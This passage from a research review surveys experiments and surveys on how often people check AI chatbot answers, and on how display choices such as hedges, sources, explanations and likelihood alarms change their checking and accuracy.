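Half the participants had a chatbot with a warm manner, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth had no significant effect on how often they checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. In the statistical model, a typical participant's chance of agreeing with a wrong answer rises from about 35 percent to 53 percent. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed significance, so warmth may simply make people agree more with whatever the chatbot says, although Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant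 only for wrong answers. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy.

Everyone in this experiment had a chatbot, so it can't show whether people check less than they would without one. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues that made this comparison using medical questions. People who saw an AI's answer looked at other sources less often than people without AI, and got fewer questions right. Checking less is harmful only when the answers are bad enough. In another experiment, people who used ChatGPT to choose a product also visited fewer websites than people who used Google, but they chose just as well.

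### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each designed to have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot about each puzzle and another 121 had no chatbot. The chatbot was right about half the time and otherwise confidently gave the tempting wrong answer. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

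The 80 percent figure needs two qualifications. First, it leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Counting those, people followed the chatbot's wrong answer on 42 percent of the puzzles where it would have been wrong. Second, the wrong answer was the one people tend to think of on their own. People with no chatbot got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, compared with 69 percent for people whose chatbot was wrong. The bad advice therefore added about 14 errors per 100 puzzles, and many of the people who followed it would probably have made the same mistake without it.

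Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They inferred the level of scrutiny from people's answers and did not observe it directly. People could check the chatbot only by working through the puzzle, which leaves no record. Someone who did so and got 10 cents would have taken the chatbot's matching answer as confirmation.

People usually did better with this chatbot than without it, even though it was wrong half the time:

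| Condition | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with the chatbot available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 46% | about 51% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 63% |

The formula for benefit accuracy predicts this, because in the first four rows people working alone were right less than half the time. The benefit accuracy for these puzzles was therefore at most 50 percent, well below the 70 percent in the 2007 review.

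In the last row, people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Working alone, they were now more accurate than the chatbot. Following it blindly on half the puzzles would have lowered their score to about 57 percent. They avoided most of this loss by rejecting 42 percent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20 percent among people without the reward and feedback, and by following slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave introduced the reward and the feedback together, so it is unclear which mattered.

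Even these people followed more than half of the wrong answers, but they had little chance to learn. Each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, and its answers were wrong on about three. People typically opened the chat on about half of the puzzles, so many would have seen only one or two errors. As in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, everyone's chatbot was right half the time, so the results can't show how accuracy affects what people accept.

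### Links that few people open

Many chatbots now cite sources, which should make their answers easier to check, but the students Ouyang and Narechania observed rarely used the links. They used ChatGPT's links most, with a hover rate of about 22 percent and a click rate of about 12 percent. ChatGPT cited an average of 9.5 sources per answer, so if the click rate is the share of links that students opened, they opened about one source per answer, and one good source may be enough to check an answer.

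More worryingly, students also accepted answers from systems with poor sources. Ouyang and Narechania rated the accuracy of each system's sources from 1 to 4. ChatGPT averaged 3.25 and the Chinese model Qwen 2.27, yet students often agreed with Qwen too without opening its links. The nine systems differed in layout, writing style and number of links as well as accuracy, and a study of 12 students can't separate these influences.

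Checking a chatbot's answer takes more than opening a link. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers each use chatbots for half an hour on work they had already planned. The participants did not know the study was about checking. They had trouble tracing where statements came from, and some answers did not match the sources they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed sources that the text never referred to, and ChatGPT sometimes gave none at all. Google's Gemini had a built-in function for double-checking answers, but none of its users in the study tried it. The tasks mattered to the people doing them, which is rare in this research, but nobody knew how accurate the chatbots were on them.

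An unchecked answer may also harm whoever provides the chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to chatbots that organizations offer to their customers, patients or staff. It cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, but a tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

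Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. They also separate trying to check from succeeding, a difference that mattered in the mirror question. By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined skepticism. Their comparison covers how the errors arose in each study but not how often, so it can't be used to find the accuracy at which people stop checking. They found no study that tested whether people check answers on some topics more than others, such as medical advice more than shopping tips.

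### The claim that 92 percent never check

According to AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026), a page that promotes an online quiz, 92 percent of AI users never fact-check the answers. The page attributes this figure to an unnamed 2025 report.

The claim that 92 percent of people never check AI answers probably comes from a survey of about 1,000 American web users. *The AI Trust Gap* (Martin, 2025) reported that 7.71 percent of them always follow the links in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. Another 11 percent usually do, and more than 40 percent rarely or never do. The headline was that only 8 percent "always check sources". Exit78 seems to report the same result as about 8 percent of people who "consistently check" AI answers. Subtracting 8 from 100 gives the 92 percent.

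The meaning changed in three ways. The survey covered search summaries, but the claim is about AI tools in general. Respondents answered about clicking links, but people can also check by searching elsewhere, as most of the checkers did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The biggest mistake was to treat everyone who doesn't *always* click, even someone who clicks for 99 answers out of 100, as someone who *never* checks.

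People may also skip the links without believing the summary. About 21 percent of respondents said they never trust AI Overviews, and many of them may scroll past the summaries. Only 2 percent of people who never click the links always trust the summaries, compared with 63 percent of those who always click. If trust made people stop checking, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps people who check find that the summaries are usually right. But only about 78 people said they always click, and some of them may have chosen "always" for every question.

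Other surveys give very different figures. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers people in several countries who had seen AI answers in their search results. The security company F-Secure (2026) asked about chatbots. The radio station Q92.3 published results on AI-generated information in general. The last row repeats figures from the survey of American adults by Warren and colleagues.

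| Survey | What people reported on | Most frequent checkers | In between | Least frequent checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martin | Clicking links in AI Overviews | 8% always | 11% usually | Over 40% rarely or never |
| Reuters Institute | Clicking links in AI search answers | 33% always or often | 37% sometimes | Up to 30% less often |
| F-Secure | Checking chatbot answers | 30% regularly | 35% only sometimes | 35% rarely or never |
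| Q92.3 | Verifying AI-generated information | 17% always | About 70% | About 12% rarely or never |
| Warren and colleagues | Verifying AI responses | 1.4% always | 94.7% some of the time | 3.9% never |

The share of people who always check or click ranges from 1.4 to 17 percent, partly because the questions and samples differ. None of these surveys supports the claim that 92 percent never check. The surveys don't measure how many answers people check, and respondents may misremember how often they do it. In the F-Secure survey, almost 90 percent of respondents said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, so some may have been embarrassed to admit how rarely they did it.

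The surveys give only weak evidence that experienced users check less. In the survey Q92.3 published, 14 percent of daily AI users said they always verify answers, compared with 17 percent of all users. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more, and that people who trusted them more opened fewer outside pages. Heavy use may make people check less, or people who feel little need to check may use chatbots more. Daily users also receive more answers, so always checking would take them much more time.

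### Approving an agent's work

Some AI systems now act as agents, carrying out tasks such as editing files or writing software and sometimes pausing for a person's approval. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) applies Shaw and Nave's term to programmers who accept an agent's code as if there were nothing left to check. Osmani thinks most engineers do this without noticing, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

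Software companies can easily log how often users approve an agent's actions, but the approval rate measures agreement rather than checking. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and 98 are correct. A user who examines every action and catches both errors approves 98, while one who clicks "approve" without reading approves all 100. This difference shrinks as the agent improves, so a very high approval rate is almost useless for judging whether anyone is checking. If the rate rises as users gain experience, they may have stopped reading, or they may have learned to give the agent tasks it does well.

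A more useful log would record whether the user opened the changed files before approving them, and for how long. Even that would miss some checks, such as when a programmer accepts code without reading it and then tests it. Tests are weaker evidence if the agent that wrote the code also wrote them, because it may have made the same mistake in both. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, can do harm before anyone runs a test.

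## Same accuracy, different checking: what the display changes

Training that includes deliberate failures makes people check more carefully, but most chatbot users never get any training. Designers can still influence how often they check by changing the display. A display can make checking easier, change how accurate people think the system is, or show which outputs are most likely to be wrong. Experiments that varied the display while holding accuracy fixed have found each of these effects.

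### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

An ordinary alarm looks the same whether the evidence for a hazard is strong or weak. A likelihood alarm has an extra signal, such as an amber light, for weak evidence. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared the two in the chemical plant simulation from the Berlin experiments. Both alarms flagged 68 of every 100 containers, and 29 of them were faulty. The ordinary alarm showed a red light for all 68. The likelihood alarm showed red for 16 containers, 14 of them faulty, and amber for the other 52, of which 15 were faulty.

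Sixty people took part, and half of them had a button for checking. Those with the button responded as follows:

| Signal | Chance that the container was faulty | Checked | Followed without checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary alarm, red | 43% | 92% | 1% |
| Likelihood alarm, amber | 29% | 92% | 1% |
| Likelihood alarm, red | 88% | 37% | 63% |

People checked amber lights just as often as they checked the ordinary alarm's red lights, but they skipped most checks on the reliable alerts. This reduced the total from about 63 checks per 100 containers to about 54. Under the scoring, this was sensible because a check could save more than twice as many points on an amber light as on a reliable red one. A wrong decision lost 2 points, so following a reliable red light without checking lost 0.25 points on average, while ignoring an amber light without checking lost 0.58.

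The skipped checks did little harm. Following ten reliable red lights without checking leads to about one needless repair, and people with the check button made equally few wrong decisions with either alarm. People with the likelihood alarm also completed more chemical orders, whether or not they could check. The checks in this experiment were quick and always correct, which is rarely true in a real plant.

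Among people who could check, trust in the ordinary alarm rose slightly during the session, while trust in the likelihood alarm fell. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest this happened because people with the likelihood alarm mostly checked its least reliable alerts. We estimate from the checking rates that about 65 percent of their checks revealed a false alert, compared with 57 percent for the ordinary alarm. A display that directs people to doubtful outputs may therefore make them underestimate the system as a whole.

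Other experiments found smaller benefits or none. Wickens and Colcombe saw no advantage in adding a third level to pilots' collision alerts, though Wiczorek and Manzey object that those levels indicated the distance between aircraft, not the chance that the alert was right. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* found no benefit from likelihood alarms when checking became more burdensome. This is surprising, because people save more by skipping a burdensome check. Perhaps the burden also discouraged people with ordinary alarms from checking, which would have left fewer needless checks to remove.

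Labelling an alert as doubtful can also lead people to miss real faults. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested 44 students, none of whom could check whether an alert was genuine. Some were given an alarm with red, amber and yellow alerts. They responded to all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 18 amber ones, but to only one of the 34 yellow ones, about six of which were genuine. Compared with an ordinary alarm, the graded alarms reduced needless repairs but not missed faults.

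### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

A chatbot's answer can carry a similar warning in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Yazan and colleagues cite the same experiment for its comparison of people with and without AI. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but".

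| | No AI | AI, no hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Reported searching the internet themselves | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The smaller changes with impersonal hedges could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in searching among the three groups with AI. But within the first-person group, people reported searching more often when an answer had a hedge (34 percent) than when it didn't (23 percent).

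The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge could make people trust the chatbot less without helping them find its errors. This worked well because the chatbot was wrong half the time, but the same hedges could do harm in a more accurate system. In the first-person group, a hedge raised the share of correct final answers from 44 to 52 percent when the chatbot was wrong, and lowered it from 92 to 89 percent when the chatbot was right. If both effects stayed the same size, random first-person hedges would help only if the chatbot was right less than about 74 percent of the time. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 57 percent. These figures are rough, but they show why a very accurate chatbot should hedge only when it is more likely than usual to be wrong.

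Hedges did not significantly change the average time people spent on a question. But people who saw first-person hedges trusted the system less, rating their willingness to use it at 2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges. That caution is appropriate for a chatbot that is wrong half the time, but would be excessive for one that is rarely wrong.

### Showing which part of an answer is doubtful

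A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part needs checking. Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment with medical questions included a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with step-by-step uncertainty scores. With the diagram, people clicked fewer links and searched the web for 25 percent of questions, down from 34 percent. A single score for the whole answer did not significantly reduce link clicks or web searches.

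Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer for themselves and so saw less need to look elsewhere. One participant said they did not verify the answer because the tool had summarized all the key information. But the arguments and scores came from the same model as the answer, and language models are often overconfident when they estimate their own uncertainty. Adding such a diagram to encourage checking could instead reduce it.

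The drop in checking may have done little harm. People with the diagram got 65 percent of questions right, compared with 66 percent for people with no uncertainty display. They also searched more selectively, using the web for 34 percent of the questions the chatbot got wrong but only 16 percent of those it got right. People with no display searched about equally often in both cases. The diagram seems to have led people to skip searches mainly when the chatbot was right, perhaps because weak arguments stood out. The chatbot gave only four wrong answers in the experiment, so this pattern may not hold for other questions.

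People took about as long with the diagram as without it. They were less confident in their final answers when they had it, although those answers were no less accurate.

In the *U-Lens* (2026) experiment, participants read long chatbot answers and had to spend exactly five "verification credits" on each, choosing what to check. The comparison display labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Because the number of credits was fixed, the experiment can show whether a display helps people choose what to check, but not whether it makes them check less.

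### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many also link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links separately. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with prewritten answers from a fictional chatbot. Half the answers were wrong. Each person saw some answers with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

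| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Minutes spent when it was right | Minutes spent when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

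Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. The explanations seem to have made the chatbot look more accurate without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources made answers easier to check, and people then agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. They also took about 11 seconds longer on a right answer and 30 seconds longer on a wrong one.

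The sources helped even though most people ignored them, as in other studies of chatbots that cite references. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the correct answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

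Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could spot the problem without looking anything up. One answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 percent of the time when it didn't. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so part of the difference may come from the particular questions. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, which suggests that pointing out contradictions could direct people to errors without making them distrust many right answers.

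### Evidence without a verdict

In the experiments on explanations and sources, people could ignore the extra material. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check when they do look at it. Their 162 participants judged whether details, such as where a study took place, were correct after an AI tool had supposedly extracted them from science articles. About 70 percent of the details were right. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the tool's answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

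Overall, the three groups judged about equally well, with 86, 83 and 81 percent of their judgements correct. But they made different kinds of mistakes. We calculated the last two columns of this table from each group's accuracy and how often it accepted the tool's answers:

| Material | Seconds per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
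| Three retrieved passages | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| Model-written explanation | 25 | 98% | 41% |

Both the passages and the explanations made checking faster. With passages, people still caught most errors but rejected about one right answer in six. With explanations, they rejected hardly any right answers but missed most of the wrong ones. They also rated the extraction tool as more trustworthy, although it was equally accurate in all three groups.

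Which display is better depends partly on the tool's accuracy. Suppose these rates stayed the same with a tool that was right 95 percent of the time. In 1,000 answers, people shown passages would miss about 10 errors and reject about 150 right answers. Those shown explanations would miss about 30 errors, reject about 18 right answers and finish roughly two hours sooner. Even ignoring the time, passages would be better only if missing an error was more than about six or seven times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. People would probably reject fewer answers, though, from a tool they knew to be that accurate.

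The experiment's design also put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including wrong ones, but told participants that another AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have misled people less.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) separated evidence from verdicts more carefully. They asked people to judge whether sentences written by a chatbot were accurate. Another AI model had researched each sentence online. Different groups saw different parts of its work, such as search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. Participants could also do their own research. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence and was right about 60 percent of the time.

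Only one display helped when the model was right without doing harm when it was wrong. It showed search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict. On sentences the model judged correctly, this display raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. On sentences the model misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, not significantly different from the 61.5 percent they achieved without help.

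Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86 percent on the sentences the model judged correctly, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people on those it misjudged. People shown only the evidence therefore disagreed with more of the model's correct verdicts than people who saw those verdicts. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference to accuracy on either set of sentences.

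Evidence stopped helping as people gained experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and a display that included the verdict and the model's confidence made people less accurate than they were without help. A display that works for beginners may need to change as they improve.

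### Sending only doubtful answers to people

A designer can also decide which answers people check. Jain and colleagues accepted their model's answer whenever its confidence was above 62 percent and used people's judgements for the other 280 sentences. Those sentences were 15 percent of the total, but we estimate from the published accuracies that they contained 47 percent of the model's errors.

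The model alone got 87.7 percent of the sentences right. Using the majority view of several people for the doubtful ones raised this to 89.3 percent, and giving those people evidence raised it to 91.3 percent. The researchers picked the cutoff of 62 percent because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so a new set might show a smaller gain. Nobody checked the other 85 percent of sentences, where the model made about 125 errors.

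This method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. A follow-up paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested it on a wider range of tasks, including answering questions about long documents and detecting deception. The method raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions.

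Xu and colleagues also took questions on which the model had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7 percent. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right, but did not rise significantly where the suggestions were wrong. Selecting low-confidence questions had not made people much better at catching the model's mistakes.
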